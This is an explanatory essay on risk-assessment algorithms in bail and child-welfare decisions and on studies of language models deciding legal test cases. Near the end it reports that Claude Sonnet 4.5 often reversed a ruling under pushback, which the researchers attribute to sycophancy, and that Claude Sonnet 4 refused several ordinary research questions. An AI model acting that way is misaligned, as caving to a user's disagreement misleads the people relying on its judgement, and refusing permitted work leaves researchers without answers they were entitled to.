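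*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over the COMPAS risk score. ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. It also reported that black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to have been rated low risk, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against black people. Northpointe replied that similar shares of black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend, so the rating meant the same thing for both groups.

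Both descriptions of the data were right. To see why, take one group of defendants and a tool that rates each of them high or low risk. Chouldechova's argument uses four quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do *not* reoffend whom the tool rated high risk.
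- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who *do* reoffend whom the tool rated low risk.

Northpointe's defence was about PPV, and ProPublica's complaint was about FPR and FNR. All four are tied together. If the group has N members, then *p*N of them reoffend, and the tool correctly rates *p*N × (1 − FNR) of these as high risk. For every correct high-risk rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, simply because of what PPV means. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − *p*)N, gives the false positive rate:

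FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In this example, two groups of 1,000 people differ only in their base rates. The tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 350 | 210 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
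| Of these, rated high risk | about 233 | 140 |
| False positive rate | about 0.47 | 0.20 |

In both groups, 60% of the people rated high risk reoffend. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be rated high risk as those in group B. This can happen even if the tool does not use group membership.

If the tool instead had a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, with the false negative rate still at 0.3, it would rate 350 reoffenders and 100 others in group A as high risk, for a PPV of about 0.78. A high-risk rating would then mean a 78% chance of reoffending in group A and a 60% chance in the other group, and Northpointe's critics would have a new reason to object. When base rates differ, a tool can have equal PPVs, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates only if it never wrongly rates anyone high risk.

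In the Broward County data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate were the same for both groups, that difference in reoffending alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Critics of ProPublica said its cut-off for "high risk" was too low, but Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at a higher cut-off.

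### Choosing a measure and a cut-off

The identity shows that the two kinds of equality conflict, but not which one a court should want. It matters to a judge that a high-risk rating means the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would have returned to court and stayed out of trouble has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is how often people like him get a rating that could keep them in jail.

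*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as the measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that the rate depends on who else is in the group. If police began arresting many more white people for trivial offences, most of them would get low scores and not reoffend. The white false positive rate would fall, although nobody's score had changed. But equal PPVs are only as meaningful as the records of reoffending. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a tool can look accurate because it predicts whom the police will arrest. The PSA has the same weakness, since two of the three outcomes it predicts are arrests.

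A court also has to decide how high a risk justifies detention. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as costly as wrongly rating someone high risk. If those are the only costs, and the first is *k* times the second, detention is worthwhile when the chance of reoffending exceeds 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold is about 28% if *k* is 2.6 and about 6% if *k* is 15.

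For New Mexico's new-arrest score, the higher threshold would mean detaining everyone who scored 4 or more, about a third of the defendants in the study. The lower threshold would mean detaining every defendant, because even among those who scored 1, about 8% had a new arrest or charge. No one can determine from the New Mexico records whether 2.6 or 15 is the right number.

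## What judges and caseworkers do when shown a score

A risk score can affect a defendant only by changing what somebody does. PBS Wisconsin described a hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the prosecution wanted a man to pay $300 to be released and his lawyer asked the court to release him on a signed promise to return. The official in charge thought it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", so the man did not have to pay.

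Nobody can tell from this hearing how much the score mattered in general. Officials often agree with a score because they would have made the same decision without it. To measure the score's effect, researchers need to compare similar cases with and without it. Dane County agreed to an experiment that let them do this.

### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff in Dane County calculated the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for people appearing at their first hearing after arrest. Staff gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout showed the scores, the person's age and criminal history, and a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that this split was essentially random because a clerk gave out the case numbers in sequence and prosecutors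 could not manipulate them.

A separate formula combined the scores with local policy and resources to recommend either a signature bond (release on a signed promise) or cash bail. Cash bail is not the same as detention, because some people pay it and go home. With or without the printout, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

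*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, one for each person arrested. The table compares the judge's decisions with the formula's recommendations, including recommendations the judge never saw.

| | Printout withheld | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and formula agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge gave a signature bond, formula recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
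| Judge set cash bail, formula recommended a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge followed the recommendation in about three-quarters of the cases where it was visible. But the judge also agreed with it about 70% of the time without seeing it, so showing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. When the judge disagreed with the recommendation, the judge was usually more lenient.

### Counting errors that nobody saw

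The researchers also asked whether the printout made decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of decision as errors: giving a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble, and demanding cash from someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The second error cannot be observed, because nobody can see how a person on cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

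Random assignment solves part of this problem. The counts that Imai and colleagues published for new arrests show how:

| | Printout withheld (943 cases) | Printout shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Let *s* be the share of these people who would avoid a new arrest if they got a signature bond. Nobody knows *s*, but it should be the same in both groups apart from chance, because the last digit of a case number is unrelated to anyone's character. Without the printout, 52.4% of people got a signature bond and were not arrested again, so *s* − 52.4% must have faced cash bail unnecessarily. With the printout, the figure is *s* − 53.1%. Subtracting one from the other removes *s* and shows that unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7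 points. Mistaken signature bonds fell by about 1.1 points, so total errors fell by just under 2 points.

A drop that small could easily be chance. A simple calculation from these counts gives a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the true effect could still be a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Using slightly updated data and adjusting for people's characteristics, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in errors for missed hearings, new arrests or new violent arrests.

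Their method assumes that the printout affects defendants' later conduct only through the judge's decision. The assumption fails if the judge tells a defendant about the recommendation and the defendant behaves differently as a result. The official at the hearing PBS Wisconsin described mentioned the assessment aloud, so the assumption may not hold perfectly, but such remarks seem unlikely to have had much effect.

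### The formula on its own

Nobody in the trial had their bail decided by the formula alone, so comparing it with the judge runs into the selective labels problem again. Outcomes are missing for the people whom the formula would have released on a signature bond but who got cash bail from the judge, 7.4% of the cases with a printout. The researchers first assumed that all of these people would have got into trouble on a signature bond, then that none would have, which gave a range for the difference between the formula's error rate and the judge's. They narrowed the range by combining information from both halves of the trial. If the formula does worse than the judge across the whole range, it does worse whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

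Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the formula would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did, especially for non-white people, without significantly fewer mistaken releases. For new violent arrests, the formula's overall error rate was significantly higher than the judge's.

Which system is better also depends on how bad each error is. For missed hearings, the judge was preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent arrests, the corresponding threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds the data did not settle the question, and the formula was not clearly preferable at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. D'Amour points out that the two errors can harm different people. In lending, for example, a bad loan loses the lender money, while a wrong refusal harms the applicant in a way the lender's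 data does not record. Unnecessary cash bail similarly harms the defendant.

The judge's advantage does not show that people generally forecast better than algorithms, because the formula included a local policy about when a score is high enough to justify cash bail, and a harsh policy can turn a decent forecast into a poor recommendation. The New York simulation by Kleinberg's team, which favoured the algorithm, used a much more complex model to rank defendants afresh. The Dane County team also tried Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and found that it was also harsher than the judge. But they gave it only the PSA's inputs and no police account, and the model is now old, so this is weak evidence about what current models could do with a full file.

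### From the first year to the full trial

The final results cover all 30 months. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) found that the printout modestly shifted decisions toward its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new arrests, 45% got a signature bond when the court had the printout, compared with 58% when it did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

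These changes had no statistically significant effect on new arrests, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. The share of people with a new arrest was 28% with the printout and 27% without it. In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) told court officials that from January 2020, four years before the final report, county staff would print the assessment for every eligible defendant in custody.

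Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. The other is that bail itself had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released on a signature bond but not if given, say, low cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast could hardly have reduced crime by changing who had to pay bail.

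This second explanation also makes the accuracy results harder to interpret. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have got into trouble on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented it. They acknowledge this limitation. A judge could therefore score well on their measure by demanding money from people whose behaviour it would not change.

The printout may still have made the court more consistent. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, found what they described as a strong effect: the type and amount of bail varied less when officials had the printout. Some of that variation was probably noise, meaning unwanted differences between decisions in similar cases. Reducing this noise is fairer to defendants, who should not pay more because of the day police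 arrested them, although a court can be consistent and still too harsh.

Generalising from this trial is risky. The early analyses attribute the decisions to one judge, although the final report refers to "Commissioners", so there may have been more than one. Another judge might ignore every printout, or follow every one to save time. The person deciding also handled both odd and even cases, and could have learned from the printouts which facts raise a score, then applied that knowledge to cases without a printout. That would make decisions in the two groups more alike. The lawyers also saw the printout, which listed the defendant's criminal record, so some of its effect may have come from the lawyers' arguments or the record rather than the scores.

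### Overrides in other courts

Studies that cover many judges can show how much judges differ, though they do not randomise whether a judge receives a printout of the score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and looked for what the rest did differently. They used the random assignment of cases to judges, trained models to predict each judge's decisions, and then added details from case reports, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances.

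According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, the successful judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Both groups considered facts beyond the score, but only the successful judges seem to have picked ones that improved the forecast. This account of what good judges do is tentative, because the study covered 62 judges and the successful tenth is only about six people.

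Stevenson and Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to identify offenders whom courts could divert from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often overrode it, and that the offender's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when they did. Being black was associated with longer sentences, while the other characteristics were associated with more lenient ones. Some of these overrides may have had little to do with forecasting. For instance, youth raises a person's PSA score, but a judge at sentencing may think that a nineteen-year-old deserves another chance.

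Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that if Virginia's judges had always followed the tool, sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. That estimate rests on the risky assumption that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

Judges can also apply an even-handed recommendation unevenly by overriding it more often for some groups. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined a Kentucky reform that made release without cash bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges were more likely to depart from that default for black moderate-risk defendants than for similar white defendants. An audit of the scores alone would have missed this difference because it arose from the judges' overrides.

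Overall, risk assessment tools seem to have had small effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which combined 22 observational studies and found lower odds of both incarceration and reoffending after risk assessment was introduced. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the evidence as weak. A later review of 21 articles found little evidence that the tools widened or narrowed racial differences.

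### Screening calls in Allegheny County

When someone phones Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report suspected child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool uses the county's records about the family to produce a score, which estimates how likely the child is to end up in foster care. The screener considers the score along with what the caller said. At the highest scores, the county expects an investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

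For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some screeners the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to test whether people notice a machine's mistakes, comparing the scores screeners saw with recalculated ones. Screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overriding it required approval.

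The screeners could do this without knowing about the fault. If a caller described a child in immediate danger but the screen showed a low score, the screener could see the conflict and rely on the call. This safeguard exists only if the person has information other than the score.

Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of screening decisions and interviewed workers. The gap between the shares of black and white children investigated was smaller than it would have been if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limits. Their overrides narrowed a racial gap, while those of Kentucky's judges widened one. A narrower gap does not prove that the workers made better decisions, because an investigation can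 protect a child or put an innocent family through a frightening ordeal, and investigation rates do not show which happened.

### Automation bias and selective overriding

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An official may miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow a recommendation despite evidence against it. Selective overriding is a different failure, in which officials check or reject the advice only in some cases, such as when it conflicts with a hunch or when the defendant belongs to a group they distrust. The same official can do both, accepting scores unchecked in dull cases and overriding the score in one that draws their attention.

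*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on automation bias in a legal task. Participants judged cases based on testimony and also saw an AI assessment, which was sometimes wrong. When it was wrong, participants who gave their own judgement before seeing it stayed closer to what the testimony indicated than those who gave theirs afterwards.

Deciding before seeing advice might have kept people from benefiting when the advice was good. In the first experiment, people who saw correct advice before judging appeared more accurate. In the second, which used a larger and more varied group of participants, more trials and a finer scale, the advantage was not statistically significant. A court could have the judge record a provisional decision before opening the score. The record would also show how often the score changed the judge's mind, which is hard to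 learn from final decisions alone.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges outside the laboratory rely too heavily on risk scores. In Virginia, the scores' influence fell over time. They think this should ease fears of automation bias, but the evidence covers only a few tools, mostly in American courts where judges had long made these decisions without a score. An official who must clear hundreds of files a day, or who started the job after the software arrived, might behave differently.

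In laboratory studies of risk prediction, people often barely respond to an algorithm's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In another, by Green and Chen (2019), people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

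### When an override helps

Suppose a recommendation is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a judge overrides it in 20. If the judge picks those 20 at random, the recommendation will be right in about 14 of them, so the overrides create about 14 errors and correct about 6. The number of right decisions falls from 70 to about 62. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. The judge therefore has to find cases where the recommendation is usually wrong, although it is wrong in only 30% of cases overall.

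Judges can improve on a score when they have relevant information that it leaves out. In the invented bail case, the PSA cannot use the reason for the defendant's missed hearing, but that reason plausibly makes her more likely to attend than other people with the same score. A judge who releases her because of it is adding information. If the judge detains her because she avoids eye contact, the override probably adds only error, since a frightened person and a dishonest one can look much the same.

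The New York bail study offers evidence that judges add a good deal of error. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious offences as dangerous.

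Kleinberg's team also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves. The model could learn only the regular patterns in how judges responded to recorded facts. It left out other influences, such as fatigue and appearances, and any insight the judges gained in the courtroom. The forecasts improved as a result, so the useless influences seem to have done more harm than the insight did good, though this conclusion applies only to forecasting.

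Research on other kinds of work also gives little reason to expect a person and a machine together to do better than either alone. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don't* describes a large meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which found that AI alone did better than human-AI teams on decision-making tasks. Teams did best on creative tasks such as producing text and images. These results are averages over many tasks, and the machine does not always do better than the person. In Dane County, the judge made fewer errors than the formula on some measures.

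*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests one reason human–AI teams disappoint. People get better at weighing advice when they learn the right answer after each case, because they can see when the AI was reliable and when they themselves were. Bail judges get little such feedback. A court could regularly send each judge a list of the cases in which they overrode the score and what the released defendants went on to do, though it could not report what the detained defendants would have done.

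## How language models decide test cases

A risk score covers one narrow question, but a language model can read a whole case and give a verdict with reasons. To compare its verdicts with those of human judges, researchers need cases that both have decided. Past judgments are awkward to use because a court usually decides a case only once, and the result may be in the model's training data. Many researchers therefore write short test cases and change one detail at a time to see which details alter the verdict.

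### A war-crimes appeal

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed a test of this kind for judges. They adapted a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia into a simulated appeal, which 31 US federal judges decided. The appeal had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent (earlier rulings on the same point). If verdicts differ when only the portrayal of the defendant changes, sympathy must be affecting them.

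In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students in the same experiment had shown a similar pattern, while judges had shown the opposite. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it followed the legal rule or precedent regardless of sympathy or consequences.

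Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that they had the language model Claude draft and then lightly edited, one prompt asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and another told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The January 2025 version of the paper itself described "little success" with such prompts, and the revised abstract reports no success.

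A few prompts given to one model cannot separate the effects of its design from those of its training, so the evidence does not support the summary's suggestion that this formalism is "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. Posner gave a more plausible explanation in his 2026 lecture, as reported by the University of Chicago Law School. He said that models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions. A judge who felt sorry for a defendant is unlikely to have given that as a reason for the ruling, so models have few examples of it to learn from.

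The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o ignored sympathy in this case, but much weaker evidence of how far judges in general depart from precedent. If the 31 judges were spread evenly over the four versions, only about eight saw each one, too few to measure the effect of precedent precisely. In the lecture, Posner said that the defendant's character influenced the judges "at the margins".

### Choosing which state's law applies

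*Silicon Formalism*, a second paper by Posner and Saran, covers choice of law, which determines which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. Suppose two friends who live in one American state crash while driving in another, which limits the damages an injured passenger can claim. A traditional rule applies the law of the place of the accident. A more modern standard applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute, so a court has to weigh where the friends live, where the trip began and where the crash took place.

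In the test case, a driver gives a friend a lift and injures him in an accident. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that versions of the case differed in whether the law was a rule or a standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The 61 federal judges who decided the same problem reached inconsistent outcomes and sometimes made factual or legal errors. They followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

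A perfect score means that GPT-5 always matched the researchers' view of the correct answer. This is a fair test under the rule, since a judge who applies the wrong state's law has made a mistake. It is less clearly fair under the standard, because a judge who gives more weight to the friends' home state than the researchers did may be using the discretion that the standard allows. Counting this as an error would make the judges look worse than they were, and would make GPT-5 look better merely for weighing the factors as the researchers did. The judges' factual mistakes are still errors, because no legal standard permits them.

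### Law or justice, but not both

In some of their conditions, Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, asked models to do justice, which neither of the previous experiments did. They ran six experiments with vignettes, short invented cases in which a legal rule favoured one outcome and the circumstances of the person affected favoured another. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, made about 50,000 decisions in total.

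People balanced law and justice. When the models were instructed to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and the reasons they gave. When instructed to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

In an invented example, a law gives tenants 14 days to object to an eviction, and three tenants each object on the fifteenth day. One forgot, one had flu and one was in a coma. Someone who balances law and justice might reject the first objection, hesitate over the second and hear the third. The same person might reject even the third if it came two years late, after another family had moved in, because how much each consideration counts depends on the strength of the other. A model that behaved as Katz and Zamir describe would lack this balance. Under one instruction it would reject all three objections, and under the other it would hear anyone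 with a good enough excuse, however late.

Whoever writes the instruction therefore settles the conflict between law and justice for every case in advance, just as the programmer had to decide what counts as a vehicle before anyone arrived at the park. Aristotle's equity requires considering both the rule and the tenant, so telling a model to ignore either one does not produce it.

The result may come partly from how literally models follow instructions. Companies train them to do as the user asks, and "follow the law" can be read as an order to ignore everything else. Katz and Zamir tried several ways of softening the effect. Models became somewhat less formalist when asked to consider sympathy for the litigant, or to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding themselves, but they remained far more rigid than people.

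Posner and Saran tried much the same two prompts on GPT-4o without success. The results may differ because Katz and Zamir tested more models and cases, which gave them enough decisions to detect a small change that a single case would miss. The partial success of the prediction prompt suggests that models have learned something about how judges behave beyond the official account of how they decide cases, but make little use of it when asked to give a ruling.

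Requiring reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, although both affected people. Precedent had a strong effect on GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal, but there it was the main source of law. When a model is already following a clear rule, a precedent that supports the rule may not change its decision, and the model may give too little weight to a precedent that relaxes the rule.

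A model may also treat the strict result as the just one. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, a page on Katz's research, describes experiments about contracts in which one side faced hardship. People sometimes gave up their contractual rights and even shared the other side's losses. GPT-4o almost never shared losses, and treated strict enforcement as morally right as well as lawful. Instructing a model to be just is of limited help to the person in hardship if the model equates justice with strict enforcement.

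The models did much better on noise, since their decisions varied far less than people's. This helps a tenant whose case would otherwise depend on which judge was sitting that day. It also means that a model with a mistaken view of some kind of case will probably repeat it, while a group of judges would at least disagree. Katz proposes assessing AI decisions for bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness as well as accuracy and consistency. Sensitivity matters because a system that refuses every late objection is perfectly consistent but ignores good reasons for being late, such as a coma.

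### What models consider reasonable

Many legal standards depend on the word "reasonable". Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared models with ordinary people on 25 questions about amounts, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They recruited 500 people online and asked about half of them for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal one. They asked 26 models for the reasonable amount, putting each question to each model 20 times. The models, which came from six companies and dated from 2024 and 2025, included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

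On most questions, the models' answers fell within the range of human ones. Patel and colleagues compared the two groups using the equivalent of an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 50% means that neither group tends to answer higher. The value differed significantly from 50% on 19 of the 25 questions, but it was at least 80% or at most 20% on only four.

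Several of the differences favoured the government or companies:

| Question | People's median answer | Models' median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
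| Ban on working for a competitor after leaving a job | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues write that the typical model answer was not wildly different from the human one on any question. That is hard to reconcile with their results on immigrant detention, where the models' median was nine times as high.

The models may partly have been repeating existing law. US federal law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, which was also the models' median answer. Almost all their answers on landlords were 24 hours, which Californian law presumes to be reasonable notice. If so, the models were reporting the government's existing rules more than siding with it. That would still be a problem in a system meant to stand in for a jury, because a jury is there to bring in views from outside the government. Patel and colleagues also did not design the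 questions to detect a lean towards the government, and they call the finding preliminary.

The models' answers varied less than people's on most questions. Besides agreeing on 24 hours for landlords, most models gave $50 as a reasonable price for a permit to demonstrate in a park, in effect turning a standard into a rule. One exception was immigrant detention, where the models' answers varied more than people's.

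The models' answers were also closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and people with degrees than to those of other respondents. These differences were small, between about a tenth and a quarter of a standard deviation. On most questions the human groups hardly differed from one another.

All these results describe snap judgements. The models had to answer with only a number and could not provide any reasoning or thinking. People also answered quickly, averaging less than seven minutes for the whole survey. A juror deciding whether a shop cleaned up a spill soon enough would hear how busy the shop was and who had seen the spill, then discuss the case with other jurors. This study cannot show whether models that reason about such details would make judgements closer to people's or further from them.

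*The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) examined which facts influence judgements of reasonableness. Arbel ran over 10,000 simulated judgements, each in a separate session so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. In a negligence case, for example, he told the models in some sessions that other people commonly took a precaution, and in others that they rarely did. When judging whether someone had been careless, some models gave more weight to what others usually do than to whether the precaution was worth its cost. People did the same, although legal textbooks stress the costs.

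Arbel found that models generally responded to the same cues as people but often weighted them differently. A judge could therefore use a model to learn which facts ordinary people would care about, and perhaps to question her own intuitions. The model would be less reliable for judging how much those facts should count, which is the harder part of applying a standard.

### Good lawyers and the order of arguments

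A court also has to hear two sides, each trying to persuade it. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how models respond to competing legal arguments. They took 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models of differing ability wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judge, each receiving the facts, the legal issue and one argument for each side.

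Because the researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, each advocate would win about half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference. For two advocates who won *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* cases against each other, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as:

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 cases out of 100 and the other wins 25, persuadability is 50/200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the stronger advocate's share of wins. On average across the pairs, the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of cases, depending on which model judged.

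The researchers also reran the trials in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 argued against each other, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no legal difference. The table shows results for five judges, with Gemini 3.1 Pro replacing Gemini 3 Pro in the second column.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins in the most unequal pairing | Verdicts that changed when the order was reversed |
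|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% |

The second column suggests that GPT-5-nano, apparently the most independent judge in the first column, has trouble telling good arguments from bad ones. A model that cannot tell them apart will not favour the better advocate, and its verdicts will be close to random. When Suttle and Lillis gave GPT-5-nano an argument against its earlier decision and nothing from the other side, it changed its decision in about four-fifths of the trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in about a tenth, so its resistance to skilled advocates probably reflects a settled view of the case.

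In these one-sided trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its larger reasoning allowance reversed its decision 11% of the time when it saw only the opposing argument, and 55% of the time when the prompt also included its own earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. GPT-5.1 became less likely to change its decision with the same kind of prompt. If a judge tests a model's view by arguing with it, the model's response may therefore reflect how it reacts to disagreement more than the merits of the case.

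Openness to persuasion is good in a judge only if the better argument is what persuades. Some evidence suggests that legal substance affected the models' decisions. Two advocate models each argued against a copy of themselves before four judge models, and only one copy had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, though usually by a small margin. But the judge models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, while neither of the two law graduates who assessed the arguments ranked it last. The graduates preferred the same argument in only 100 of 180 pairs, so their assessments are also a weak benchmark.

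Human judges also respond to good lawyers, and may be influenced by who speaks first. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, so their study cannot show whether models are more easily swayed. It shows that GPT-5's perfect consistency on choice of law will not carry over to every kind of case. The appeals were hard enough to divide experienced judges, and on such cases even the most consistent model reversed one verdict in nine when nothing relevant had changed.

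### Victims, prestige and stray remarks

Several smaller studies have looked for other influences that should not affect a verdict. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) compared five models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and DeepSeek V3.1, with published results for people. In one vignette, a student named Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who returns it in one version and breaks it in the other. Lucia behaves the same way in both, but people rate her moral character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale when she is a victim. The models raised her rating by 0.5 to 1.9 points.

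This result is compatible with GPT-4o's rulings in the war-crimes appeal, which sympathy did not affect. Liu asked for a rating of someone's character, whereas Posner and Saran asked for a legal ruling. A model could rate a victim's character more highly without ruling for her. But judges and jurors have to assess character when they decide whom to believe.

Prestige mostly affected the models' decisions less than people's, and did not favour prestigious defendants. In an employment discrimination case, the models ordered a prestigious company to pay about 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one, compared with 3 times in the human benchmark. DeepSeek gave a doctor who stole from patients a sentence about a year longer than a receptionist who did the same, while the other models that answered sentenced the two similarly. Neither result is clearly a bias, because a larger award may be needed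 to deter a richer company, and a court could reasonably think that a doctor had abused a greater trust.

The variation within a single model is more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards against the prestigious company ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Ten usable answers per model for each version are too few to give reliable averages when the numbers are this scattered, so Liu's comparisons between models deserve little weight. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer several of the questions.

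Irrelevant remarks in a prompt can also change a model's answer about the meaning of a word. Harvard Law School reports that Carissa Chen put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models in more than 800,000 queries. Adding a statement such as that red is the best colour in the world shifted the models' answers to questions such as "Is a tomato a vegetable?" The same model could also give a different answer a few months later.

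Chen sees one possible use for this instability. If many models give the same answer however the prompt is worded, as they do on whether a car is a vehicle, the meaning is probably clear, while disagreement gives a court some warning that the question is open. But models trained on much the same text could agree for that reason alone, as they perhaps did about the landlord's 24 hours.

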